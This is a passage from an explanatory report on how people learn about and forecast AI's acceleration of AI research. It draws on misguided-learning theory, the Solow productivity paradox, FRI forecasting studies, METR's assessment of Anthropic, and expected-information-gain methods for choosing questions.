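At 30 she expects an output of 90 and gets it, so nothing prompts her to revise her estimate. An error of 10 points about her team has produced an error of 20 points about AI. If she had been unable to change the level of delegation, her estimate would have stopped at 43.3. Heidhues and colleagues also prove that the learner ends up further from the truth when wrong decisions reduce output more. If each point of mismatch reduced output by 0.8 instead of 0.5, the director's estimate of AI would fall to 0.

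Underrating the team does much less harm. If she were certain that its skill was 40, good results would at first raise her estimate of AI to 70. She would then delegate too much, output would fall, and her estimate would come back down to 56.7. She would lose 3.3 points of output instead of 10.

*Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* supports the theory with a laboratory experiment. Letting overconfident people try things and gather new information did not correct their beliefs, and in some cases made those beliefs less accurate.

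### A laboratory that doubts AI and one that expects an explosion

The doubting director and a leading AI laboratory that works as she does are both hypothetical. The closest real cases come from ordinary management. Heidhues and colleagues cite research on managers who respond to a subordinate's weak performance by controlling that person more closely and assigning duller tasks, which makes the performance worse.

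A whole AI company would find it hard to stay in this trap, because it can see what its rivals achieve and its staff try the tools themselves. The trap is more plausible for particular kinds of work. For example, after a failure like that of the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested, a company might stop asking AI to choose research directions and be slow to notice when newer models could do it.

A laboratory that expects an explosion can make the opposite mistake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI tools multiply a research group's output by 1.2, and that the laboratory also gives the group more people and computing power, which multiply it by 1.5. Output rises by 80%. If the laboratory's model leaves out the added people and computing power, it attributes the whole gain to AI. It then moves more resources to the group and sees another large gain, so its forecasts keep coming true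 until it has little left to move. Until then, the laboratory is in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, because it acts sensibly on its belief, and that belief fits the data better than any other its model allows.

Parts of this second case are documented. Anthropic uses AI extensively in its research, its spending on AI agents has grown, and its staff credit AI with large gains. METR concluded that AI caused most of the recent acceleration, and it didn't rely only on the company's explanation. It saw the headcount and agent spending records needed to separate AI's contribution from that of other inputs. According to the list Mowshowitz quotes, it also saw which staff members were responsible for which advances. Its finding about training compute rules out the simplest version of the mistake.

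Nobody has shown that Anthropic moved people and chips because it expected an intelligence explosion and then credited AI with the gains they produced. METR's evidence doesn't rule out a milder version of this mistake, because hiring and spending on running models both grew, and outsiders can't see how METR weighed those increases.

There is better evidence that beliefs about AI affect which data researchers can collect. Developers' confidence in AI kept some of them and many of their tasks out of METR's second trial, which made the measured benefit smaller.

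METR (2026) judged in May that the argument in Anthropic's February risk report missed the possibility of substantial acceleration in AI research. A gap in one argument doesn't show that Anthropic's researchers thought such acceleration impossible.

### Checking predictions as well as comparing models

Bayes' rule can't reveal that every hypothesis in a set is wrong because, as Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) note, a purely Bayesian learner never assigns probability to a process outside the original set. The learner has to separately check whether even the best hypothesis predicts well.

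This is easy for the coin. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the first learner favors 30% over 75% by 289 to 1. But if the coin really landed heads 30% of the time, 50 or more heads would turn up less than once in 10,000 runs. The second learner, who believes in 60%, has weaker evidence of being wrong, because 50 heads or fewer would then turn up about 3% of the time. After 200 heads in 400 tosses, the result would be just as implausible for this learner too. A wrong hypothesis takes longer to detect when it is closer to the truth, but its predictions also do less harm in the meantime.

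Suppose that AI progress runs at one doubling a year for three years, then jumps once to two doublings a year and stays there. An analyst considers only two models, one in which progress stays at one doubling a year and one in which each year's gain is 20% larger than the last. The analyst initially considers them equally likely, and measures each year's gain with an error whose standard deviation is half a doubling. These numbers are invented, and the measurements in the table happen to be exactly right.

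| Year | Measured doublings | Steady model's forecast | Compounding model's forecast | Probability of compounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.44 | 39% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.73 | 80% |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2.49 | 99.3% |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 3.58 | 87% |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 4.30 | 0.1% |

By year 6 the analyst is almost certain of compounding growth, and by year 9 almost certain of a steady pace of one doubling a year, but both conclusions are wrong. Checking the models' forecasts would have revealed the problem sooner. In year 8 the analyst is still 87% confident in the compounding model, although its latest forecast missed by more than three standard deviations. By then the steady model has missed by two standard deviations in the same direction five years in a row.

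The hypothesis missing here is that the pace of progress changed once. Epoch AI did include it when comparing how well different curves predicted later results. But a ranking shows only which of the curves is best, so an analyst also has to check whether that curve's errors are larger than measurement error can explain.

People who choose their own data need another kind of check. Heidhues and colleagues prove that their learner's false belief can pass a demanding test, because in the long run his forecast errors look exactly like random noise. He would discover his mistake if something forced him to vary his actions. The research director expects an output of 90 at her usual delegation level of 30, and she gets it. If she had to return to a level of 50, she would expect 80 and get 100. Similarly, a laboratory that expects an explosion could give two groups the extra people and chips, but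 only one of them the newest AI tools, and compare their gains.

Some forecasts about AI research are specific enough to check. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate of about twofold. The miss is evidence against the model behind the forecast, though METR's uncertainty range extends down to about 1.3. Mowshowitz also quotes a forecast of faster progress, Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year.

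Some forecasts can come true even if the estimates behind them are wrong. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. If they do report 2.5 then, they will have predicted their own answers correctly, but the true gain could still be much smaller.

A failed forecast shows that a model is wrong but not how to fix it. After an unexpected acceleration, an analyst who thinks AI progress is ordinary can add a one-off jump to the model. An analyst who thinks AI research is accelerating itself can add a temporary bottleneck after an unexpected slowdown. Either addition may be correct, but analysts can explain away almost any miss this way. A forecast is therefore a much better test if its author says beforehand how large a miss would count against the model.

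## How was the dispute over computers and productivity settled?

Economists have already had one long argument over whether a new technology was speeding up progress. In a New York Times review of a book about manufacturing, the economist Robert Solow (1987) noted that productivity growth had slowed everywhere, including Japan, during what everyone felt to be a technological revolution. "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," he wrote. Economists came to call this mismatch the Solow paradox.

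The figures supported him for years afterwards. US labour productivity (output per hour worked) grew 3.4% a year from 1948 to 1973 but only 1.2% a year from 1979 to 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. Growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs combined) fell from 2.2% to 0.3% a year.

### Four explanations

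One possibility was that statisticians were missing the gains. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2007), in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence*, trace how opinion on this shifted. In 1988 Martin Baily and Robert Gordon found that growing measurement error explained only a small part of the slowdown, but in 1996 Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman revived the suspicion by showing that productivity growth was slowest among unincorporated businesses, whose output is hardest to measure.

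Better measurement would not necessarily have helped the optimists. Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000), in *Raising the Speed Limit*, pointed out that the official figures priced nearly two-thirds of software investment as if programmers never became more productive. They recalculated growth for 1995–98, assuming that software and communications equipment prices had fallen much faster. This raised estimated output growth by 0.34 percentage points a year but lowered estimated total factor productivity growth from 0.99% to 0.85%, because the extra software and equipment counted as inputs as well as outputs.

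Another explanation was that companies owned too few computers to matter. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel made this case in 1994 and repeated the calculation in 2000, using a standard formula:

contribution to output growth = computers' share of national income × growth of the computer stock

Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, estimate that the stock of computer hardware grew about 17% a year in 1991–95 but earned only 1.4% of income, so it added about a quarter of a percentage point to annual output growth. On this account there was no paradox, because people had expected too much from a small stock of machines.

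Nobody can observe the income that computers earn, so Oliner and Sichel assumed that computers yield the same net return as any other investment. For personal computers in 1997, they put this return at about 4%, then added 30% for depreciation and 34% for falling prices. A computer therefore had to earn 68% of its value in a year to be worth buying. If companies were wasting money on computers, the formula would still attribute growth to them, and the waste would show up as weaker total factor productivity.

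The economic historian Paul David argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that new technologies raise productivity only after people reorganise their work around them. Econlib (2007) dates the invention of the dynamo to 1866. Electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1899, and reached about half only around 1920. Many factories at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old layout. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the building. In 1993 Paul Krugman considered whether computers would bring gains after a similar delay. He rejected the idea and worried that productivity growth might even fall.

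Gordon gave the most pessimistic explanation, that computers did little for the businesses that used them. In 1999 he argued that all of the recent improvement in trend productivity had come from computer manufacturing.

### The surge of the late 1990s

By then productivity growth had picked up sharply. Oliner and Sichel put it at 1.61% a year in 1991–95 and 2.66% in 1996–99. Jorgenson and Stiroh found a similar speedup over slightly different years, from 1.37% to 2.37%. Computers were now central to growth, even under the formula that had once made them look unimportant. Hardware's contribution to output growth rose to about 0.6 percentage points a year, because the stock was growing 36% a year and earning 1.8% of income.

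The table compares their explanations with Gordon's, from a comment published with Jorgenson and Stiroh's paper. The rounded breakdown of their figures comes from Sichel's comment in the same volume. All numbers are percentage points of annual growth in labour productivity.

| | Oliner and Sichel | Jorgenson and Stiroh | Gordon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periods compared | 1991–95, 1996–99 | 1990–95, 1995–98 | 1972–95, 1995–99 |
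| Speedup | 1.05 | 1.0 | 1.35 |
| From using information technology | 0.46 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| From making it more efficiently | 0.26 | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| From the business cycle | not separated | not separated | 0.54 |
| From everything else | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.19 |

Information technology accounts for about two-thirds of the speedup in productivity growth in Oliner and Sichel's estimate and about half in Jorgenson and Stiroh's. Gordon's agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he took his figures for using and making computers from Oliner and Sichel.

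The surge most weakened the view that computers had almost no effect. It fit the view that the stock of computers had been too small, since the same formula explained both the weak years and the strong ones. David's explanation also predicted late gains, but if better-organised companies were getting more out of their computers, total factor productivity should have risen in the industries that used them most. Jorgenson and Stiroh found that finance and other services, which had invested heavily, still lagged. They allowed that poor measurement of these industries' output might be part of the reason.

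Measurement error mattered, though not mainly in the way economists had suspected. Jorgenson and colleagues report that the government first estimated 1996 productivity growth at 0.8%. It raised the estimate to 1.9% a year later, largely because a new survey showed that people had worked fewer hours than first thought, and to 2.7% by 2007. So for a while, analysts who saw no sign of a revival were reading the latest official figures correctly.

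### Who changed their minds

Jorgenson and colleagues say the surge surprised virtually everyone. In January 1997 the US Congressional Budget Office forecast that productivity would grow 1.2% a year over the next decade. In January 2001 it forecast 2.7%. Oliner and Sichel used the same method as before but changed their conclusion about how much computers mattered.

Academic opinion moved almost as fast. In a July review of a book by Sichel in *Science*, Bakos (1998) wrote that several economists were still puzzled by the modest figures. Two years later, Sichel judged that economists largely agreed that information technology had driven the speedup, and Meade wrote that the "received wisdom" was that the paradox had gone. By then the argument had lasted about 13 years since Solow's remark, but only about four or five since the acceleration began.

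Gordon partly changed his mind. The revised national accounts published in October 1999 contradicted his claim from that year that nothing had improved outside computer manufacturing. In 2000 he accepted that computers had raised productivity both in the factories that made them and through the extra equipment that other workers used. But he attributed 0.54 points of the speedup to a temporary boom, because output grows faster than hours in a strong expansion and the difference later disappears. He also found that, without the makers of durable goods, about 12% of the private economy outside farming, the trend had improved by only 0.05 points after adjustments. He concluded that Solow's paradox "survives intact for most of the economy".

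Sichel agreed that nobody yet knew how much of the surge was permanent, and thought economists might not find out until after the next recession.

### The slowdown after the mid-2000s

Productivity kept growing quickly from the 2001 recession through 2005, which counted against Gordon's view that much of the surge was cyclical. Jorgenson and colleagues noted that information technology was contributing less than before the dot-com crash, but forecast productivity growth of about 2.5% a year for the next decade. They saw little evidence of a return to the slow growth of the 1970s and 1980s.

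That return was already beginning. The economist Chad Syverson calculated in 2017 that US labour productivity had grown 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 but only 1.3% from 2005 to 2015, about half the forecast. He also argued that unmeasured digital services, such as free apps, were too small to explain the gap. Gordon, whose own 2006 forecast had been much lower, argued in a 2016 book that computers had given the economy one strong decade, which was now over. Paul Starr, reviewing Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's optimistic book about digital technology, *The Second Machine Age*, objected that recent advances had not yet produced sustained gains in productivity.

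The economists had thus settled what caused the surge several years before they learned whether it would last. Jorgenson and his co-authors were more accurate than Gordon about the cause but less accurate about the future.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson, combines David's delay with the problem of measurement. Companies that adopt a technology such as computers or AI also have to retrain staff, redesign their processes and build new software. National accounts record the hours spent on this work, but mostly not the value of what it creates. Measured productivity therefore looks too low while companies are investing. Later the improved processes raise output, but the accounts don't include them as an input, so measured productivity grows too fast.

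The table uses invented numbers for a company with 100 workers. In years 1 and 2, ten workers reorganise the company while the other 90 keep making its products.

| Year | Workers reorganising | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 20%, although the true gain is 8%. Even that gain may be only an ordinary return on the reorganisation, which took 20 units of work and now yields 8 a year. That is an annual return of 40%, less than the return required of a personal computer in 1997. If the new processes wear out as quickly as computers did, total factor productivity has not risen.

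Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% above the official level if it counted the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software. They inferred the size of this investment from how far companies' stock market values exceeded the value of their physical assets. The same method would be harder to trust for AI, because share prices partly reflect investors' hopes for AI, which are in dispute.

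The J-curve also fits almost any figures, since someone who believes in AI can attribute weak productivity growth to hidden investment and strong growth to the returns on that investment. Testing the idea would require measuring the hidden investment separately.

### AI in the national figures

The economist Daron Acemoglu applied the logic of small shares to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that within ten years companies would profitably hand about 4.6% of tasks to AI, cutting the cost of those tasks by about 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a total factor productivity gain of about 0.66% over the whole decade. The weak point is the share of tasks, which could rise much further as models improve.

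In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that the gains had become visible. He put US productivity growth for 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, and suggested that the country was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to the payoff. Around the same time Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, echoed Solow, saying that AI was everywhere except in the economic data.

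One good year is weak evidence for Brynjolfsson's reading. His estimate relied partly on a downward revision to the number of jobs, and later revisions could raise or lower it. The revival of 1996 similarly emerged from a revision to hours, and the first ten official estimates for that year had a standard deviation of 0.58 points. Spending on chips and data centres can also raise output per hour by giving each worker more equipment, as computers did in the 1990s, without any gain in total factor productivity. The company-level studies of AI assistants show that some workers get more done, but they don't establish a gain for the whole economy.

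### How far the comparison goes

In the dispute over AI, Naam now accepts that Anthropic's progress has sped up, as Gordon accepted that productivity had, but he still doubts that the speedup will feed on itself. The economists could at least find the exact source of their disagreement, because they used the same public accounts and similar formulas. Gordon could take another team's estimates, subtract the effect of the business cycle and show what was left. Outsiders can't do this with the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

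The comparison is weakest on feedback. Engineers already used computers to design better chips, but Oliner and Sichel acknowledged that their framework did not model the technical improvements behind the investment. Computer prices fell 15% a year in the early 1990s and 28% a year from 1995 to 1998, and the models took these declines as given. Gordon, asked whether such progress would continue, said economists had no way of judging. The models had no equivalent of the feedback elasticity, so economists could settle the cause of the surge without estimating it. The later slowdown suggests that the feedback loop in computers stayed below the threshold, but like the history of other industries, it provides little evidence about AI research.

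AI research could also speed itself up enormously before national productivity figures showed it. Oliner and Sichel estimated that total factor productivity in computer manufacturing grew 16% a year in the late 1990s, but the industry produced only 1.3% of output and so added 0.22 percentage points to national productivity growth.

Economists also had time to correct their mistakes. The Congressional Budget Office could revise its forecasts every year. When it was pessimistic about productivity, it forecast a deficit of $278 billion for 2007, and four years later it forecast a surplus of $573 billion for that year. If AI research does become self-sustaining, 13 years may be far too long to wait for agreement.

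## Have informed forecasters converged as evidence on AI arrived?

AI forecasters have had less time to settle their disagreement than economists, who had years of public accounts to draw on in their argument about computers. But some forecasters have written down probabilities and then faced opposing arguments or new evidence, so their records are a rough test of the theory.

### Weeks of argument about AI risk

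The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions, ran a tournament in 2022 in which specialists and skilled general forecasters disagreed widely about threats to humanity. In April and May 2023 it followed up with an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides of a question work together to find out why they disagree.

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 22 participants spent dozens of hours reading and debating. The "concerned" group were all specialists, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on other subjects. The concerned group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

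The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by about one point.

The journalist Dylan Matthews argued, in an article quoted by the blog Ethical Psychology, that if the two groups had differed mainly in what they knew, weeks of sharing information should have closed much of the gap. The concerned group's final odds were still about 200 times the sceptics'. This looks like the case of the insider and the sceptic after they had shared all their evidence, but with a much larger difference in priors.

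However, the two groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon AI would do serious harm. The study also took place just after GPT-4 appeared, before nearly all the evidence on acceleration, and it asked about catastrophe, which even a self-sustaining acceleration might not cause.

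### A pilot study of acceleration

Two years later, FRI helped METR ask about acceleration directly. For *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters. It asked how likely it was that "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the earlier pace. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a model that uses twice the computing power with algorithms twice as efficient counts as a fourfold increase.

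| Median probability | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | over 18% | below 0.5% |

The superforecasters and experts expected to nearly agree about acceleration once AI could do month-long research. Almost all of the change was in the superforecasters' forecasts. Their answers imply a Bayes factor of about 2.5 for such an ability, while the experts' imply a factor close to 1. Medians of such small groups can hide large changes by individuals, and METR calls the results only suggestive.

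Some results would not have brought the specialists and superforecasters closer together. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI outscoring people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many of them already expected it by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the specialists would think a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical.

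The extreme events included a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 and a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. Both groups raised their estimates for these events by similar proportions when they supposed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, so they remained far apart, like the believer and the sceptic.

The groups also understood the question differently. Experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had matched people at almost everything, while superforecasters were split on this. Some of their disagreement about the effects of such an acceleration therefore came from having different scenarios in mind.

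These are forecasts of how people would change their minds. METR's later estimate of a doubling doesn't show whether the forecasts are right, because it covers one company and well-specified tasks, and the deadline is still two years away.

### One report, several reactions

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 was a natural experiment, because people with different views saw the same evidence on the same day. The table gives the positions several of them held afterwards and the mechanism that seems to best explain each position. Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is a term from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI so good at research that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI.

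| Who | Position after the report | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | Median date for SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027 | Different prior |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Median date for SAR moved from about the end of 2028 to 2027 | Different prior |
| Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind | 10–20% chance of a runaway feedback loop within three years | Different prior |
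| Paul Christiano, Alignment Research Center | About a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year | Different reading of the signal |
| David Holtz, OpenAI, and Seb Krier, Google DeepMind | Sceptical of the finding | Different reading of the signal |
| Ramez Naam | Anthropic has sped up, but benchmarks exaggerate AI's abilities | Different reading of the signal |
| Dean Ball, OpenAI | AI helps to build AI, but does not run the process | Different question |
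| Zvi Mowshowitz | Just under 50% for SAR in 2027 | No surprise |

Most of these people had more than one reason, so the classification is a matter of judgement.

**The AI Futures Project** has the best record of earlier views because it publishes its forecasts every few months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the length of tasks AI could complete was growing faster than he had thought and partly because of his own impression of Claude Opus 4.6. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had shortened only slightly.

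The change in November was much larger. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) started from the 1.7-fold speedup due to AI that METR's figures imply. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the team's model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 had been below 4%. The whole team now expects SAR in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and names METR's report as the biggest single reason.

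Lifland and Kokotajlo used to differ by about a year or more in their forecasts and now agree on the year. Theory predicts this convergence for people who interpret evidence in the same way and rule nothing out. They also share a model and an employer, which made them more likely to converge.

Their method depends heavily on METR's estimate being right. They kept only the model's simulated futures that matched a 1.7-fold speedup, and in those the median date for SAR was February 2027. When they also required a match with a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the median date moved later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. But the model gave the observed result less than a 4% chance, so it may be misspecified, in which case the simulations they kept are only its least inaccurate ones. They looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

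Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of 1.15 to 1.3 times looks too low against METR's central figures, but it could be right if the true value is lower in METR's range. If the overall acceleration were only 1.3 times and AI caused 80% of that increase, AI's own contribution would be about 1.2 times, which is within his forecast.

The Redwood Research post on Mythos set a test in advance, which few others did. Its author would have radically shortened their forecasts if they had come to believe that AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. Under Greenblatt's rule, a fourfold productivity gain with computing power unchanged would speed up research about 2.1 times. METR's central estimate is somewhat lower than that, so a reader who had adopted the test could consistently have shortened their forecasts by a smaller amount.

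**Christiano and Mowshowitz** agree that the report is credible but disagree about how much it added. Christiano formerly led AI safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he was speaking for himself in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). The one-in-three estimate he gave there assumes that companies do not slow down. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Christiano's reasons. He said his most obvious past mistake was expecting slower progress, and that two recent developments had changed his mind a great deal: AI's performance in mathematics and computer science research, and the news from METR and Anthropic, which he called the main update of the preceding days.

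According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano argued that AI had produced more mathematical advances in October than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. He conceded that machine learning is messier and more limited by computing power. The strength of his comparison therefore depends on how much of AI research resembles mathematics, which the mathematical results cannot show.

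METR's access to private data mattered to Christiano because benchmark scores alone are noisy, and METR said the rest of the evidence agreed with them. He treated the report as a check on how the signal is produced, like the audit that could have changed Tom's mind about benchmark tuning. Mowshowitz called it "the null METR report", meaning that anyone should have expected its result from the published curves and the companies' own statements. Six weeks earlier, in a document about Opus 5.5, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

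Mowshowitz's account is coherent, since news that a person already expects should change their view little. But he recorded his surprise at other people's surprise after the event, when it is easy to misremember having expected it. His later forecast is also less extreme than those of the people he criticised for updating late. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50% and worries that some people are now overreacting.

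Several sceptics question what the report measured. According to Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Holtz and Krier's side objects that Anthropic's redactions left the public report without enough evidence, and that the company's capabilities may be growing because its spending on computing power is growing even faster. Naam concludes from Google's and OpenAI's data that forecasters are the ones who need to update.

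Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI soon published richer data on its own research. It found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's, even though many of its employees used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. This fits nostalgebraist's suggestion that OpenAI's speedup came earlier and Anthropic was catching up. The data make it harder to treat Anthropic's pace as the industry's, but they don't refute METR, which studied a different company.

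**Ball** separates weak from strong recursion and thinks even the weak kind could bring faster gains over the next year or so than any so far. He sees little sign of the strong kind in METR's finding, partly because people probably chose the well-specified tasks on which Anthropic's models are improving. He and Kokotajlo could agree about the pace of progress in 2027 and still disagree about whether to call it recursive self-improvement.

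Erdil and Kokotajlo come closest to disagreeing only about priors. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), published three weeks after the report, both consider whether better AI could keep speeding up AI research, with fixed computing power and roughly fixed data, until years of progress fit into months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%, so his odds are at least four to nine times Erdil's. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

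They agreed on more than Patel had expected, including that even Erdil's probability is high enough to require a serious plan. The remaining gap between them is far smaller than the gap between the two groups in 2023, but those groups were answering a different question, so comparing the gaps doesn't measure convergence.

### What the reactions cannot show

These commentators are not a random sample. People who changed their minds dramatically had a reason to write about it, and journalists had a reason to quote them. An economist who was unmoved by METR's report and wrote nothing about it would not be included. Mother Jones describes the community most worried about AI as a small world and notes that many of its premises remain contested.

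The reactions are not independent either. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, the statistician Häggström (2026) wrote that recent events had already been shortening his timelines and that Christiano's interview shortened them further. Christiano had relied partly on METR, and METR on Anthropic's data. Readers who treat these sources as separate evidence are therefore counting some of the same data more than once.

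Isolating the report's effect is also impossible because other evidence arrived around the same time. The mathematical results came in October, Anthropic told investors shortly before the report that it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and OpenAI's data followed. People also gave probabilities for different milestones and deadlines, and made different assumptions about whether companies would slow down.

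The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier in April, August and November. By the Reflection rule, a long run of revisions in one direction would suggest that the forecasters were underreacting to evidence. But if each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time.

It is uncertain even how much of the disagreement comes from priors and how much from readings of the evidence, because a single probability given after the event fits many combinations of the two. Someone who gave 20% may have started at 5% and found the report strong evidence, or started at 20% and ignored it. Telling these cases apart would have required commentators to also state in October how likely METR was to report a doubling if progress was becoming self-sustaining, and how likely if it was not.

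## Which observations would move both sides?

An observation can settle an argument only if it is much more probable on one view than on the other. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the Bayes factor, measures how diagnostic the observation is. Both sides have to state their probabilities before anyone knows the result, because afterwards almost anyone can find a reason why they expected it. Few commentators did this before METR's report. Both sides also have to say beforehand what would count as a faulty measurement. Someone who suspects that benchmark tuning might spoil a test can allow for it in their probabilities, which brings the Bayes factor closer to 1, but can't raise it for the first time after the result goes against them.

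The table applies this to the believer, who starts at 60%, and the sceptic, who starts at 5%. In each pair of percentages, the first is the probability of the observation if progress is self-sustaining, and the second is the probability if it is not. All the numbers are invented.

| Observation | Believer's probabilities | Sceptic's probabilities | Believer moves to | Sceptic moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
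| A new model sets a record on a coding benchmark | 95%, 95% | 95%, 95% | 60% | 5% |
| Staff say a new model makes them ten times as productive | 60%, 20% | 50%, 50% | 82% | 5% |
| Progress speeds up for a year while staff and computing power stay fixed | 40%, 4% | 30%, 3% | 94% | 34% |

Both people expected a new benchmark record whichever view is right, so seeing one changes neither person's view. Only the believer finds the staff survey persuasive. A speedup with fixed inputs is much rarer, and they disagree about how likely it is, but both think it is ten times as likely if progress is self-sustaining as if it isn't. If it doesn't happen, the believer's confidence that progress is self-sustaining falls to 48% and the sceptic's to 4%.

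### How much a question could teach

A large Bayes factor is of little use if the observation almost never occurs. Expected information gain takes this into account. It starts from a measure of how uncertain a person is about a hypothesis to which they give probability p:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit at 50% and zero when the person is certain. The expected gain from a yes/no question is the person's uncertainty now, minus the average uncertainty they expect to have once they know the answer:

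expected gain = H(now) − [P(yes) × H(after yes) + P(no) × H(after no)]

The believer gives the speedup with fixed inputs a 26% chance and expects to gain 0.14 bits from finding out whether it occurs. That is about 15% of the information the believer would gain from learning for certain whether progress is self-sustaining. The sceptic gives the speedup a 4% chance and expects to gain 0.03 bits, which is still about 10% of the sceptic's maximum because the sceptic was less uncertain to begin with. Neither expects to learn anything about the question from the benchmark record.

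*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute used a similar idea to find better questions about AI. They interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events, at least 10% likely, that would change that probability substantially. Some events were conditional on earlier ones, which gives the method its name. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with clear rules for settling them. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen.

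McCaslin and colleagues compared some of the questions from the interviews with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular websites. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. The best popular question scored 0.28% of the maximum possible informativeness, and the best one from the interviews scored 6.34%. But that question was about AI causing large-scale deaths, so waiting for the answer would be a bad way to settle the disagreement.

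The ranking rests on eight people's guesses about how they would change their own minds, and researchers can't start checking most of them until 2030. The method was also expensive, but it gives good reason to think that popularity is a poor guide to which questions matter, since people often follow a question for its own sake rather than for what it would tell them about something else.

### Questions that close a gap

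Both sides can learn something from the answer to a question without moving closer to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* suggests that when people disagree a lot, no single question is likely to reduce the disagreement much, because if one could, they would already disagree less. Under Bayes' rule, people can expect a question to narrow the gap only if they give different probabilities to its answer.

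The believer gives the speedup with fixed inputs a 26% chance, and the sceptic gives it 4%. So the sceptic expects the believer's probability for the disputed claim to fall from 60% to about 50% on average, while the believer expects the sceptic's to rise from 5% to about 12%. If both had given the speedup a 26% chance, neither would have expected the other to move on average. The most useful questions are therefore those on which the two sides make different forecasts about the near future. The adversarial collaboration found few of these, and most of the disagreement about AI risk was not about anything that would happen by 2030.

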